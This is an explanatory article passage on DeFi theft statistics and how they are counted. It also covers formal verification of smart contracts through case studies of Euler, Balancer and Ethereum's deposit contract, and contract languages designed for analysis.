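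Steady losses could still mean lower risk if people had more money in DeFi, and Immunefi reports that deposits grew substantially. It estimates that thieves took about 0.42% of the value deposited on Ethereum in 2025. The share of the underlying money lost may be higher, because Immunefi divides losses by total value locked (TVL), which can count the same deposit twice. Immunefi's totals for individual blockchains can be too high. A flaw in the exchange Balancer cost $128 million across six blockchains in 2025, and Immunefi counts the full amount against each of them, though its industry-wide totals count the theft once.

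Immunefi also found that the median loss fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025. That could happen without any theft getting smaller, if researchers recorded small thefts more thoroughly than before. For example, the median of five thefts of $1 million, $3 million, $6 million, $20 million and $600 million is $6 million. Adding four thefts of $50,000 lowers the median to $1 million, although the total barely changes. More thorough recording also increases the number of reported attacks, which is a reason for caution about records such as the 99 incidents that DefiLlama (2026) counted in the second quarter of 2026.

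### Why the categories overlap

One theft can fall into several categories, because a bridge is a kind of victim, a stolen key is a method, and a flash loan is a source of money. Immunefi's shares for 2022 therefore add up to more than 100%, with bridges at 73% of losses, infrastructure failures such as stolen keys at 30.7%, and attacks such as reentrancy and oracle manipulation at about 19%. Much of the overlap comes from the Ronin and Harmony bridge thefts, in which the attackers used stolen keys. Those two thefts cost $724 million, or 28% of the year's losses, which is nearly the whole infrastructure share.

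Listing each theft under only one type avoids double counting but leaves out other parts of the attack. In October 2026, an attacker used flash-loaned tokens to win two of the three seats on the body that governed the X100 project, then approved a payment from its treasury in the same transaction. DefiLlama listed the $4.75 million loss under governance. It listed a $1 million theft from Fence Finance, which also depended on a flash loan, under share accounting. Labels like these could explain some of the recorded decline in flash-loan attacks, although better oracles are also a plausible explanation.

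The label given to a large theft can greatly change a category's share of losses. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) records $939.86 million in losses for the first half of 2026, including $63.15 million from bridges. The $292 million KelpDAO theft is too large to be part of that bridge figure, so it must be in the residual category, "other protocol". Counting it as a bridge loss would raise the bridges' share from 7% to 38%.

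DefiLlama lists about $107 million in losses for November 2026 and labels 45% of that "protocol logic". But most of that share comes from a $40 million theft from an exchange, Mercado Bitcoin, where attackers compromised a system and emptied the company's wallets. DefiLlama lists the technique as unknown. The other thefts labeled "protocol logic" make up less than 8% of the month's losses.

### What auditors find and what thieves take

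Beyer collected 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 auditing firms and sorted them into about twenty categories, partly with a language model. The table compares some of these categories with the losses from the 218 incidents.

| Category | Share of audit findings | Share of money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic errors | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Access control | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Price manipulation | 4.3% | 8.6% |
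| Reentrancy | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Stolen keys | Negligible | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | Negligible | 19.5% |

Stolen keys and deception caused 43.9% of the losses. Including attacks through third-party software and attacks on governance brings the share to 49.6%. Beyer calls all four "human-vector" attacks.

This total depends on how individual exploits are classified. Beyer describes Ronin as a theft of keys, but the four types add up to only $502 million for 2022, less than the $624 million that Ronin lost. The calculation must have counted Ronin elsewhere, and moving it would raise the overall share from 49.6% to about 58%. Leaving Beanstalk out would lower the share. The total includes its $181 million loss, but the attacker passed a proposal with flash-loaned votes, which is closer to exploiting the contract's voting rules than to stealing a password.

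The Bybit theft shows why audits rarely mention these problems. Bybit's funds were in a contract that required several people to approve changes, and the attackers tricked them into approving a disguised upgrade. Auditors had reviewed the contract but not the interface the signers used to approve changes. A conventional audit covers a particular version of the source code, but usually not how a company stores its keys or trains its staff.

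Logic errors are a common audit finding but cause few losses, which may be a sign that audits work, since developers can fix what an auditor finds before thieves exploit it. Beyer also points out that the findings and the thefts come from different populations of contracts. Projects with at least one audit accounted for 105 of the 218 incidents and 55% of the losses, but this is weak evidence against audits. Nobody has counted the audited projects that thieves tried and failed to rob, and a project with a lot of money is both more likely to pay for an audit and more attractive to attack.

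Gattermayer and colleagues checked whether any auditor had reviewed the part that failed. They found earlier public audits for 68 of their 135 incidents. In 46 cases, the attack went through something outside the scope of every audit they found, and these cases accounted for 94.4% of the losses, or 72.1% without the two largest thefts, KelpDAO and Drift. In 20 cases, an auditor had reviewed the relevant code, and those attacks cost $35 million in total. The closest audit was a median of 18 months old.

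Two of the three researchers work for ack3, which sells audits. A finding that most losses come from failures outside an audit's scope protects auditors' reputation and helps sell broader reviews. The calculation without KelpDAO and Drift makes the result more credible, but only one person classified each case, and 20 cases are too few to estimate how often audits miss flaws.

### Averages when a few thefts dominate

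The eight largest thefts in Beyer's data accounted for 50.6% of the losses, and the twenty largest for 71.4%. The average loss across all 218 thefts was about $36 million, but hardly any were close to that size.

In two of Beyer's smaller categories, a single incident accounts for most of the losses. The twelve phishing incidents had an average loss of $126 million and a median of $6.5 million. Without Bybit, the average would be about $7 million. The four incidents in the bridge exploit category, which excludes bridge thefts filed under other causes, had an average loss of $148 million. The largest, from BNB Bridge, cost about $586 million, and the other three cost about $7 million combined.

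Legitimate Intervention Framework fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.33 to the losses in 705 cases since 2011. If the exponent describes the share of thefts above a given size, a tenfold increase in size makes thefts only about 21 times rarer (10^1.33). A distribution like this has infinite variance, so the average can jump with each new record even after hundreds of thefts. Real losses have a limit, because thieves can't take more than a victim holds, but it is very high for a large exchange.

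Yearly trends have the same weakness. Immunefi's total rose by $146 million from 2024 to 2025. Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost $223 million in 2025 through an arithmetic error, and the total would have fallen without that theft. A trend that depends on a single error is weak evidence of how well programmers write contracts in general, although a fair comparison would also remove the largest theft from 2024.

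Large thefts can also give two datasets similar totals even when their incident counts differ. For the first half of 2026, The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) reports Immunefi's total of $972 million from 207 incidents. Gattermayer and colleagues count 135 incidents, but their total is only 3% lower. The KelpDAO and Drift thefts, which together cost $577 million, are large enough to make up most of either total, so dozens of small thefts make little difference.

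### Binance and the total for 2026

On 29 October 2026, DefiLlama put the year's losses at $2.372 billion from 320 incidents, an average of $7.4 million each. Later that day, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

The attackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026). The analysis firm TRM Labs said they had compromised the system that authorizes Binance's transactions. A Hong Kong lawyer said they may have "hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money" without stealing the key. Binance later said the attackers used a fake job interview and a tampered advertising tool to reach engineers' computers, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The breach began in June. TRM Labs was highly confident that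 the attackers were the group behind the Bybit theft, which the FBI attributes to North Korea.

DefiLlama labels the technique "Key Leaked via Infrastructure", but also reports that Binance found no evidence of leaked wallet keys in its preliminary investigation. The $6.3 billion is also a gross figure. Stablecoin issuers and others in the industry froze roughly half of the stolen assets, and Binance promised to cover the losses.

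By 6 December, DefiLlama had recorded $8.855 billion in losses from 383 incidents that year, and Binance accounted for 72% of the total. The average loss had tripled to $23 million, but without Binance it would have fallen to $6.5 million.

Even a single month's total depends on what counts as a crypto theft. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that the security firm PeckShield counted $268.8 million in November, about half of it from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. DefiLlama's total for the month is much lower, partly because it does not list the bank. CertiK's total was $268.2 million, almost the same as PeckShield's, and *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that eleven wallet breaches caused 77% of CertiK's total.

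### How much of the money was lost through code

Even if flawed contracts had caused every theft in 2026 except the one from Binance, they would account for only 28% of the losses. KelpDAO and Drift lost their money in other ways. If Bitget, another exchange, also lost its $387 million in another way, the upper limit falls to 17%.

Contract flaws account for a larger share of incidents than of losses. Based on DefiLlama's descriptions, about 16 of November's 49 incidents came from mistakes in an application's on-chain code. These cost nearly $13 million, an eighth of the month's losses, though they were a third of the incidents. DefiLlama found that logic flaws were the most common type of attack in the second quarter but cost less on average than infrastructure failures. Compromised keys and permissions accounted for 16 of that quarter's 99 incidents and 45% of the losses.

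Immunefi found that logic flaws caused about $605 million in losses in 2025. That was 89% of the money DeFi protocols lost, but only about 18% of Chainalysis's total for the same year. The 89% figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to deposit money in a lending contract, while how an exchange protects its keys matters more to its customers.

Neither percentage measures how often programmers make mistakes. Beyer cites work by Perez and Livshits, who found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. The money at risk was concentrated in a small number of contracts. The cost of a bug therefore depends heavily on how much money the contract holds, and bugs in empty contracts don't appear in these statistics.

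Withdrawal limits like Hydration's can also reduce the cost. In November 2026, an attacker used an accounting flaw to inflate a balance on the trading platform Arcus and withdrew $2.23 million. A limit on the bridge's withdrawal rate blocked another $3 million. The previous month, a 24-hour delay had allowed the lender Sovryn to stop seven withdrawals after an attack. A similar limit can reduce the damage from a stolen key, so the code may affect the size of a theft even when the cause is a deceived employee.

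## Formal verification of Solidity contracts

Formal verification aims to rule out attacks before a contract is deployed, whereas withdrawal limits and delays reduce losses after an attack has begun. It involves proving mathematically that the code satisfies a stated property. The proof covers every input, not just those that a tester chose to try. But it applies to a model of the code, which is a translation of the code into logic, and it establishes only the property that someone wrote down.

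### One invariant in a toy token

An obvious invariant for a token contract is that the balances in its table add up to the total supply. Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues, in *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*, show how a simple transfer function can break it. The function does four things in order:

1. It checks that the sender has enough tokens.
2. It calculates the sender's new balance by subtracting the amount from the old one.
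3. It calculates the recipient's new balance by adding the amount to the old one.
4. It stores the sender's new balance, then the recipient's.

This works if Alice pays Bob. But suppose Alice has 20 tokens and sends 18 to herself. The function calculates 2 as the sender's new balance and 38 as the recipient's. It stores 2 as Alice's balance, then overwrites it with 38, so she gains 18 tokens.

A programmer who never thought of an account paying itself would not test for it. A verification tool finds the case by combining the code with the opposite of the invariant and passing the result to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that meet a set of conditions. Here the conditions are that the total is right before the transfer and wrong afterwards, so any solution reveals a bug. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the function preserves the invariant for every sender, recipient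 and amount.

The tool can track how each stored change affects the total, so it doesn't have to add up all the balances. The sender's old balance is b and the amount is a.

| Case | Storing the sender's balance | Storing the recipient's balance | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different accounts | −a | +a | 0 |
| Same account | −a (from b to b − a) | +2a (from b − a to b + a) | +a |

The fix is to store the sender's new balance before reading the recipient's. The second update then always adds a, and the total stays the same in both cases. The tool must also show that the contract starts with a correct total and that every other function preserves it. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of transactions.

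The repaired toy function still lets anyone steal. It takes the sender's address as an input and never checks who is calling, so a thief could name Alice as the sender and themselves as the recipient, and the balances would still add up. Real tokens do check the caller, but if a programmer forgot that check, proving this invariant would not reveal the mistake.

### The main tools

The Solidity compiler includes a verifier called the SMTChecker. It looks for general mistakes, such as dividing by zero or paying out more ether than the contract has, and for violations of conditions the programmer wrote into the code. One of its engines examines each function in isolation, according to the security company LevelBlue, so it can warn about a state the contract could never reach. The other tries to infer invariants that hold across many transactions. Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*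 explains that a warning that something "might happen" means the solver ran out of time before it could decide.

The Certora Prover checks contracts against rules that users write in a separate language. It analyses the compiled bytecode, so it can also expose compiler errors. Researchers have used K, a framework for defining programming languages mathematically, to define what each EVM instruction does. A tool called Kontrol uses that definition to prove properties of contracts. Halmos runs a programmer's ordinary tests with symbols in place of particular values, and follows every path through the code up to a limit.

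| Tool | What it analyses | Loops of unknown length | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMTChecker | Source code | Tries to find an invariant | Compiler errors |
| Certora Prover | Bytecode | Copies the loop body once by default | Bugs that its simplifications hide |
| Kontrol | Bytecode | Accepts an invariant from the user | Errors in the definition of the EVM |
| Halmos | Bytecode | Follows two repetitions by default | Bugs that need more repetitions |

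All four miss any property that nobody has specified.

### Loops

Gas ensures that every loop ends, but the number of possible repetitions is usually far too large to check one by one. *Formally Verifying Loops* (Schaffranek, 2024) illustrates the problem with a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop and should return n(n + 1)/2. Halmos checked only n = 0, 1 and 2 because its default limit is two repetitions, and the Certora Prover, with a default of one, checked only 0 and 1. Both tools warned that they had left paths unexplored.

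Users can turn that warning off. Certora's *Loop Unrolling* gives the example of a function that counts up to n and returns the result, with a false rule that the result is always below 5. With a limit of two repetitions, the default mode reports a problem at n = 3 because the loop needs a third repetition. The "optimistic" mode ignores every input that needs more than two, so the false rule passes. Certora warns that this mode can hide bugs, though it is useful for checking short loops quickly.

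A loop invariant covers every repetition. In Schaffranek's example, the running total after i repetitions is i(i + 1)/2. This is correct at the start, when both are zero. The next repetition adds i + 1, which gives

i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.

That is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i, so it holds however long the loop runs, if the numbers stay small enough for the EVM to store. Somebody has to find the formula, and that is harder for a lending contract than for a sum. Loops can also be hard to spot, because the compiler adds its own to copy text and lists.

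Limited checking can still be worthwhile. If a function has three inputs and only one controls a loop, Halmos can cover all values of the other two. A fuzzer, which calls a contract with many random inputs, tries only a small sample of those values but might run the loop for longer. Schaffranek therefore recommends using both.

### Unknown contracts and difficult arithmetic

When a contract calls code that the tool hasn't seen, the safe assumption is that this code may do anything, including call the contract back. This assumption would expose the repeated withdrawals in the toy bank, but it also produces false alarms when the other contract is harmless. The Ethereum Foundation's *SMTChecker and Synthesis of External Functions* (2021) describes how the SMTChecker analyses such calls and how it lists the transactions that lead to a failure.

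A user can reduce false alarms by replacing the call with a summary, a short description of what the other code does. But if the summary states that a token transfer always delivers the full amount, the proof won't apply to STA, a token that destroyed 1% of every transfer. Certora's *Prover Approximations* warns that such simplifications can make the tool miss real bugs.

Solvers also struggle with multiplication and division of unknown quantities, which every AMM depends on. Georgiou explains in *Designing Solidity Contracts That Don’t Fight Formal Verification* that no procedure can solve all such problems over whole numbers, so solvers use methods that may never finish. Operations on individual bits are solvable in principle, but a 256-bit number has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Developers often mix both kinds of operation to save gas, which makes the code especially hard to verify. If the solver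 times out, it has neither proved the property nor found a violation.

Summaries can also keep a solver from timing out. Sagiv and colleagues, who work on the Certora Prover, replaced Uniswap's price calculation with an unknown function. They specified only that a higher position on the price scale means a higher price, and how to convert a price back to a position. This reduced the number of difficult operations from about 90 to 3, and a rule that had timed out finished in 36 minutes. The proof applies to the real code if the real calculation has the specified properties, which someone must check separately.

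### The Ethereum deposit contract

Anyone who wants to run an Ethereum validator deposits ether in a contract that has recorded 2,565,727 deposits so far. The contract summarizes them in a Merkle tree. It computes a hash, a kind of numerical fingerprint, of each deposit, then hashes the results in pairs until one number, the root, remains. Changing any deposit would change the root. The tree has room for about four billion deposits, so rebuilding it for each new deposit would use far too much gas. The contract instead uses a short algorithm that updates the root from a few stored hashes, and it is not obvious that this always gives the right answer.

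The company Runtime Verification, with funding from the Ethereum Foundation, first proved the Ethereum 2.0 deposit contract's algorithm correct. That proof did not rule out compiler errors, as Runtime Verification's *Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Contract (Part I)* acknowledged. Park, Zhang and Rosu (2020) then verified the bytecode in *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract*. They found a mistake in how the contract handled invalid inputs. They also found several critical bugs that a proof about the source code alone would have missed, because the bugs were in the compiler for Vyper, the language of the original contract.

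The result covers only what the contract does within a single transaction, according to Runtime Verification's post of the same name. Programmers later rewrote the contract in Solidity, but the verified build came from version 0.6.8 of the compiler and the deployed one from version 0.6.11. In October 2026, *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* presented a proof that, in the deployed bytecode, each valid deposit adds exactly the right entry to the tree, uses an exact amount of gas and produces the correct log entry. The log matters more than it used to because Ethereum's validators now read deposits from it without checking them against the root.

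One statement in the same paper originally relied on a premise about another of Ethereum's system contracts, but that premise turned out to be false on the real network. A valid proof from a false premise can establish nothing about the deployed contract, so the paper now uses a premise that is true on that network.

The deposit contract suits formal verification unusually well because it is small, it doesn't depend on prices or other people's tokens, and its correct root has a mathematical definition independent of the algorithm that computes it.

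### Euler's missing solvency check

In March 2023, an attacker took about $197 million from Euler, a lending platform. Euler let customers borrow against their own deposits until their debt reached 95% of their collateral. Anyone who liquidated an account got its collateral at a discount of up to 20%. The donateToReserves function let customers give collateral to the platform but did not check whether they could still cover their debts.

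Suppose an attacker puts up $50 and borrows until the account has $1,000 of collateral and $950 of debt.

| Step | Collateral | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Build the position | $1,000 | $950 |
| Donate $400 | $600 | $950 |
| A second account takes the collateral and $480 of the debt | $0 | $470 |

The attacker controls both accounts. The second one gains $120 because it receives $600 of collateral for taking on $480 of debt. Subtracting the original $50 leaves the attacker a profit of $70. Nobody will repay the remaining $470 of debt, and the $400 donation covers only part of it. The real attacker did this on a far larger scale with flash loans.

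The invariant from the toy token would not have caught this, because the donation adds to the reserves exactly what it takes from the customer. The missing property was that no customer's action may leave an account unable to cover its debts. In *Euler Incident POC*, anajuliabit (2023) found this rule in Euler's own list of invariants but no test for it in the project's invariant checker, and wrote one that fails because of donateToReserves. Stephens, who runs the security firm Veridise, reports that requiring every function that changes a balance to run the solvency check also works and is simpler. donateToReserves is the only function in that contract that breaks this rule. Both demonstrations came after the theft, when the flaw was already known.

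Euler Finance's *War & Peace* explains that the developers added the function to fix a smaller bug and sent the change to an auditor that also insured the platform and had up to $10 million at stake. Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that this firm, Sherlock, took responsibility for missing the flaw. Omniscia, another auditor, said the function was outside the scope of its work, according to CryptoPotato. Euler Finance's *Audits* also lists Certora as a reviewer but doesn't show whether Certora checked this function, so the theft isn't clear evidence of a failed proof. The attacker eventually returned the money.

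For Euler's second version, Certora proved a property that the developers called the "Holy Grail". Euler Finance's *Securing Euler* describes it as a guarantee that an account's health won't change unless its balances or the prices of its assets do. Read literally, that would not rule out the original attack, because a donation changes the donor's balance. Sagiv and colleagues quote a stronger description, in which accounts stay healthy under all conditions. That can't be literally true, because a fall in prices can make any borrower insolvent. A useful rule must allow for price changes but prevent customers from making themselves insolvent.

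### Balancer's rounding error

On 3 November 2025, attackers began draining Balancer's stable pools, which trade tokens of similar value. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) put the loss at about $128 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) reports that about $45 million was later recovered.

Balancer's code multiplied the amount a trader wanted by an exchange rate before working out the price, and rounded the result down. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of OpenZeppelin, give a typical calculation from the attack:

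17 × 1.0581 = 17.99, which the code rounded down to 17.

The contract therefore charged for 17 units when the trader was taking almost 18 units' worth, a discount of about 5.5%. A unit here is the smallest possible amount of a token, so the same rounding would save the trader almost nothing on a purchase of 17 whole tokens.

To make the error matter, the attackers almost emptied the pools by exchanging pool shares for the other tokens. They did not need to own the shares, because Balancer let traders combine many swaps and settle the difference at the end. They then made many tiny purchases, each of which lowered the contract's calculated value for a share. Finally, they bought the shares they owed at the reduced price and kept the remaining tokens.

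Programmers had noticed the rounding and wrote in a code comment that they expected its effect to be minimal. In an earlier version, they also wrote that no error would occur unless someone replaced the function that supplied the multiplier. From July 2021, Balancer's developers replaced that function in several types of pool, so that the multiplier included an exchange rate.

| Review | What it covered | What it found |
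|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, 2021 | Older types of pool | The new multiplier was not in the code it reviewed |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Linear pools | The rounding problem, with "undetermined severity" |
| Certora, 2022 | Stable pools | Proofs of two properties |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | The type of pool later attacked | The library for stable-pool arithmetic was out of scope |

The table draws on the firms' own accounts, and each firm has a reputation to protect. Still, Trail of Bits admits in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that its auditors saw the problem but could not determine whether it was exploitable.

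Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) reports that the company had proved that the sum of users' pool shares could never exceed the total supply, and that nobody could create new shares without adding assets to the pool. The first property is nearly the invariant from the toy token. Neither property restricts the price of a swap, so the attack violates neither. Certora had also simplified the stable-pool arithmetic to make the proofs easier, which it acknowledges can hide small rounding errors.

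Certora now suggests two properties that would have exposed the flaw: swapping one token for another and back must never make a profit, and no operation may reduce the value of a pool share. The second is stronger. In a simplified pool that always trades one unit of token A for 1.0581 of token B and rounds down, buying 17 units of A costs 17 of B, and selling them back returns 17, so a test of one purchase and one sale finds nothing. But eight such purchases cost 136 of B, and selling all 136 units of A together returns 143. The share-value rule would fail at the first purchase, when the pool gives up A worth 17.99 of B for 17 of B.

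So plausible invariants existed, but proving them might still have been infeasible. For Balancer's third version, Certora proved the swap-and-back rule on a simplified pool because the real calculations were too complex, and added tests for the rest. Trail of Bits considers fuzzing the most effective technique for checking rounding, and used it in April 2021 to find similar errors elsewhere in Balancer.

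### How many attacks the tools could have stopped

Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, ran five automated tools on contracts from 127 real attacks that had cost $2.3 billion. The tools flagged the relevant flaw in 11 of the attacks, which accounted for about $149 million of the losses. All 11 involved reentrancy, and one tool, Slither, found them all. Slither also produced 69 reentrancy reports that did not correspond to the attacks.

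The study tested only tools that run without user input. None of them could check a property such as Euler's solvency rule, so the results don't measure formal verification. As with audits, the sample also leaves out attacks that developers prevented by fixing the bug first.

Chaliasos and colleagues estimate, without testing it, that tools with user-written properties could have prevented another 47 attacks, or 37%. They counted all the attacks in two categories, missing checks and logic errors, so the estimate assumes that someone would have written the right property each time. The paper also gives a combined total of 75 preventable attacks, but that seems to include all 32 attacks of types the automated tools were designed to detect, not just the 11 those tools found. Adding 47 and 11 gives 58, or 46%. In a survey for the same paper, 59% of developers and 48% of auditors already used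 at least one tool that can find logic errors.

In 2023, Zhuo Zhang and others studied 462 defects from audit contests and 54 real exploits, and concluded that existing tools could not detect about 80% of exploitable bugs. *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks* (2024) explains that they distinguished bugs a tool can recognize with a test that works on any contract, such as reentrancy or arithmetic overflow, from bugs that have no such test. Most exploitable bugs are of the second kind because, as with the accidental giveaway contract, whether the result is wrong depends on what the contract is for.

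### Specifications written by AI

A language model can read a contract's documentation in addition to its code, so it has some evidence of what the contract is for. *SmartInv* (2024) used models to write invariants for the kinds of bug that Zhang's group described. It reported 119 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 89,621 contracts, and developers confirmed five as highly severe.

PropertyGPT starts from 623 properties that people wrote for other contracts. It finds the most similar ones, has a model adapt them to the new contract, and uses error messages from Certora's compiler to correct mistakes. Ethernal, a software vendor, reports that PropertyGPT recovered 80% of the properties experts had written for the test contracts, and that 64% of the properties it generated matched the experts'. It detected 17 of 24 past attacks, though the model's training data may have included descriptions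 of some of them.

Both systems predate 2026, and there is less evidence of what AI has changed since then. Certora has released AI Composer, an open-source system in which a model writes contract code and formal verification checks it. The claim that it is faster and safer comes from Certora itself.

Writing proofs is easier to delegate to a model than choosing which properties to prove, because a machine can check each step of a proof. No similar check can show that a property matches the designer's intent. A model that read only Euler's donation function might propose that the reserves must grow by the amount donated. The function satisfies that rule, and a solver could prove it, but the proof would not show that a donation can leave the donor insolvent.

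Specialists have added the missing properties to the lists they check. The results Certora (2026) reports for Aave v4 include proofs that users' actions cannot make a healthy account unhealthy and that the value of a share never falls. Euler v1 lacked a proof of the first property, and Balancer v2 lacked a proof of the second.

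## Contract languages designed for analysis: Clarity, Scilla and Michelson

Solidity contracts are hard to verify partly because the language allows loops of unknown length and lets a function call someone else's code before finishing. *SCILLA* (Sergey, Kumar and Hobor, 2018) describes language design as a trade-off between what programs can do and how easy they are to analyse. Bitcoin's scripts mostly state the conditions for spending coins, so they are easy to analyse but can't do much. The EVM can express any computation, which makes its programs harder to reason about. The designers of Clarity, Scilla and Michelson tried to keep most of the EVM's usefulness while removing features that had led to thefts.

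### Clarity

Clarity is the contract language of Stacks, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin. Its designers studied common Solidity exploits and tried to rule them out in the language, according to Stacks' *Clarity*. The main restrictions are:

- A function cannot call itself, directly or through other functions.
- A program can loop only over a list, and the programmer must set each list's maximum length in advance.
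- A contract cannot call back into one that is still running.
- A calculation whose result is too large or too small to store reverts the transaction.
- A contract that calls another must handle the possibility that the call fails, or the network rejects it at deployment.

In the toy bank, the attacker's second call to the withdrawal function would fail. The network also runs Clarity source code directly, so no compiler can introduce bugs like those researchers found while verifying Ethereum's deposit contract.

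The limits on loops let a tool calculate the maximum cost of a call. If a function does the same work for each entry in a list of up to 100, its cost is at most 100 times the maximum cost of processing one entry, plus the cost of any work outside the loop. Stacks' *Latest Updates* describes an editor that displays this maximum above each function.

Stacks' *Understanding Clarity's Decidability* gives the example of GovernMental, an Ethereum Ponzi game that had to clear a record of its players before it could pay out. The record grew until clearing it took more gas than a block allowed, so the payout was stuck. A Clarity programmer can't write that function, because Clarity doesn't allow loops over records of unlimited size. Each player would have to clear their own entry instead.

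Users can also attach post-conditions to a transaction, for instance that exactly 500 STX (the currency of Stacks) must leave their account. If the contract takes 501, the whole transaction reverts. This protects the sender, but in an exploit the sender is usually the attacker, who has no reason to attach a condition that would stop the theft.

### Scilla

Scilla, the language of the Zilliqa blockchain, separates computation from communication. Sergey, Kumar and Hobor model a contract as an automaton, a machine that changes its stored state only in response to messages. Each function, called a transition, reads and updates the contract's own records. To pay someone or call another contract, it sends a message as its last step.

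Their example is a crowdfunding contract with a goal and a deadline. If donations reach the goal, the project's owner can collect them after the deadline. Otherwise, each backer can claim a refund. The refund transition looks up the backer's donation, deletes it from the records and then sends the money. A Solidity programmer could put the payment before the deletion, as in the toy bank. In Scilla, the payment has to come last, so the contract has finished its own work before the recipient's code runs.

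Sometimes a contract needs a result from another contract before it can continue. The 2018 design therefore included continuations, pieces of code that run after the other contract returns. Continuations can reintroduce reentrancy. If a programmer puts the toy bank's third step, setting the balance to zero, in a continuation, an attacker can call the bank again before that step runs. The researchers planned to translate Solidity contracts into Scilla automatically, and a faithful translation of the toy bank would preserve its bug.

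To prove properties of the crowdfunding contract, the researchers translated it by hand into Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They use "safety property" to mean an invariant, which must hold whatever messages arrive and in whatever order, and they prove it by induction, as with the toy token. A transition involves no other contract until it ends, so the proof doesn't have to consider what outside code might do in the middle. The researchers also defined properties that cover a stretch of time, such as a rule that a donation stays on record until the backer claims it. In the later *Safer Smart Contract Programming with Scilla* (2019), Sergey, Nagaraj and colleagues ran two automatic analyses on real contracts.

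The crowdfunding contract can still disappoint its backers. Suppose the goal is 100 coins and backers have given 90. The owner can donate the missing 10 just before the deadline, then collect all 100 after it. Every transition does what its code specifies. But some backers may have relied on the goal as evidence that enough other people wanted the project. No proof about the records would protect them unless someone had written that requirement down as a property.

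### Michelson

Michelson, the language of the Tezos blockchain, is Turing-complete, which means that it can express any computation, given enough time and memory (Bernardo, Cauderlier and colleagues, 2019, *Mi-Cho-Coq, a framework for certifying Tezos Smart Contracts*). People sometimes mistakenly list it among the languages that cannot. Its loops can run until the gas runs out. Michelson's designers made it easier to verify in ways other than limiting what it can compute.

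Michelson is a strongly typed language whose programs work on a stack of values. Before a program runs, a checker confirms that every instruction will find the right kind of value on the stack. Bernardo, Cauderlier and colleagues explain in *Making Tezos smart contracts more reliable with Coq* (2021) that a contract that passes this check can fail only by stopping deliberately or by running out of gas or tokens. Whole numbers have no upper limit, so they can't overflow. Division by zero gives a special empty result, and the programmer has to specify what happens then.

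A Michelson contract can't call another contract while it is running. When it finishes, it returns its updated records and a list of operations, such as payments, for the network to carry out next. This stops the attack on the toy bank, but Tezos' *Part 2*, a security tutorial, still covers reentrancy. A programmer could recreate the problem by having the bank return two operations, first the payment and then a call to itself that sets the balance to zero. If the recipient's code can call the bank between the two, the old balance will still be recorded.

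Mi-Cho-Coq defines in Coq what each Michelson instruction does, so Coq can check proofs about Michelson contracts. Given a contract and a desired result, Mi-Cho-Coq can work backwards to the conditions the input must meet.

One example is a contract that charges 5 tez, the Tezos currency, to vote for a favourite verification tool. Bernardo and colleagues prove that a call succeeds only if the voter pays at least 5 tez and names a listed tool. They also prove that a successful call adds one vote for that tool, leaves the other totals unchanged and returns no operations. A Tezos contract can pay out money only through the operations it returns, so the last property also guarantees that nobody can ever withdraw the fees. The cupcake contract had the same problem. The flaw is harmless in a teaching contract, but it shows that a correct proof can guarantee an outcome that a real owner wouldn't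 want.

They also verified a contract that makes payments only when enough of its owners have signed. Each signed message includes a counter so that nobody can reuse an old signature. They did not prove that the counter worked, because Mi-Cho-Coq covered one call at a time and could not express properties of a contract's whole lifetime or of several contracts together. Scilla's definition of safety covers a contract's whole lifetime.

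By 2021, the researchers had not proved that the interpreter on Tezos computers matched the Coq definition used in these proofs. Bernardo, Cauderlier and colleagues (2020) write in *Albert, an intermediate smart-contract language for the Tezos blockchain* that Michelson is too low-level for complex applications. Developers therefore use other languages, and the compilers that translate these into Michelson had not been verified either.

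### Whether a call ends and whether a contract is safe

Stacks calls Clarity a decidable language, although its own explanation points out that decidability is a property of problems. A question is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right answer. At least three questions about a contract are worth keeping apart:

1. Does every call end?
2. Can a tool limit the cost of a call before it runs?
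3. Can any sequence of calls put the contract in a bad state?

Gas ensures that every call ends, including on the EVM. Clarity calls would end even without gas, but guaranteeing that calls end prevents few thefts, because an attack has to finish before the attacker can keep the money.

Clarity's restrictions are more useful for limiting execution costs, as GovernMental shows. But a language doesn't have to ban recursion to make costs predictable. *Exact and Linear Time Gas Cost Analysis* presents GasBoX, a tool that calculates the exact cost of functions in advance and can handle recursive ones, and tests it on 13 standard contracts. Such a tool can't work for every program in a language with unrestricted recursion, whereas Clarity's method covers every contract that the language accepts.

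Neither answer settles whether a sequence of calls can reach a bad state. According to Stacks, a decidable language lets you "know with certainty what the program will do". That is reasonable for one call when its input and the contract's records are known. But the records persist between calls, so a contract can carry out a long computation over many short calls.

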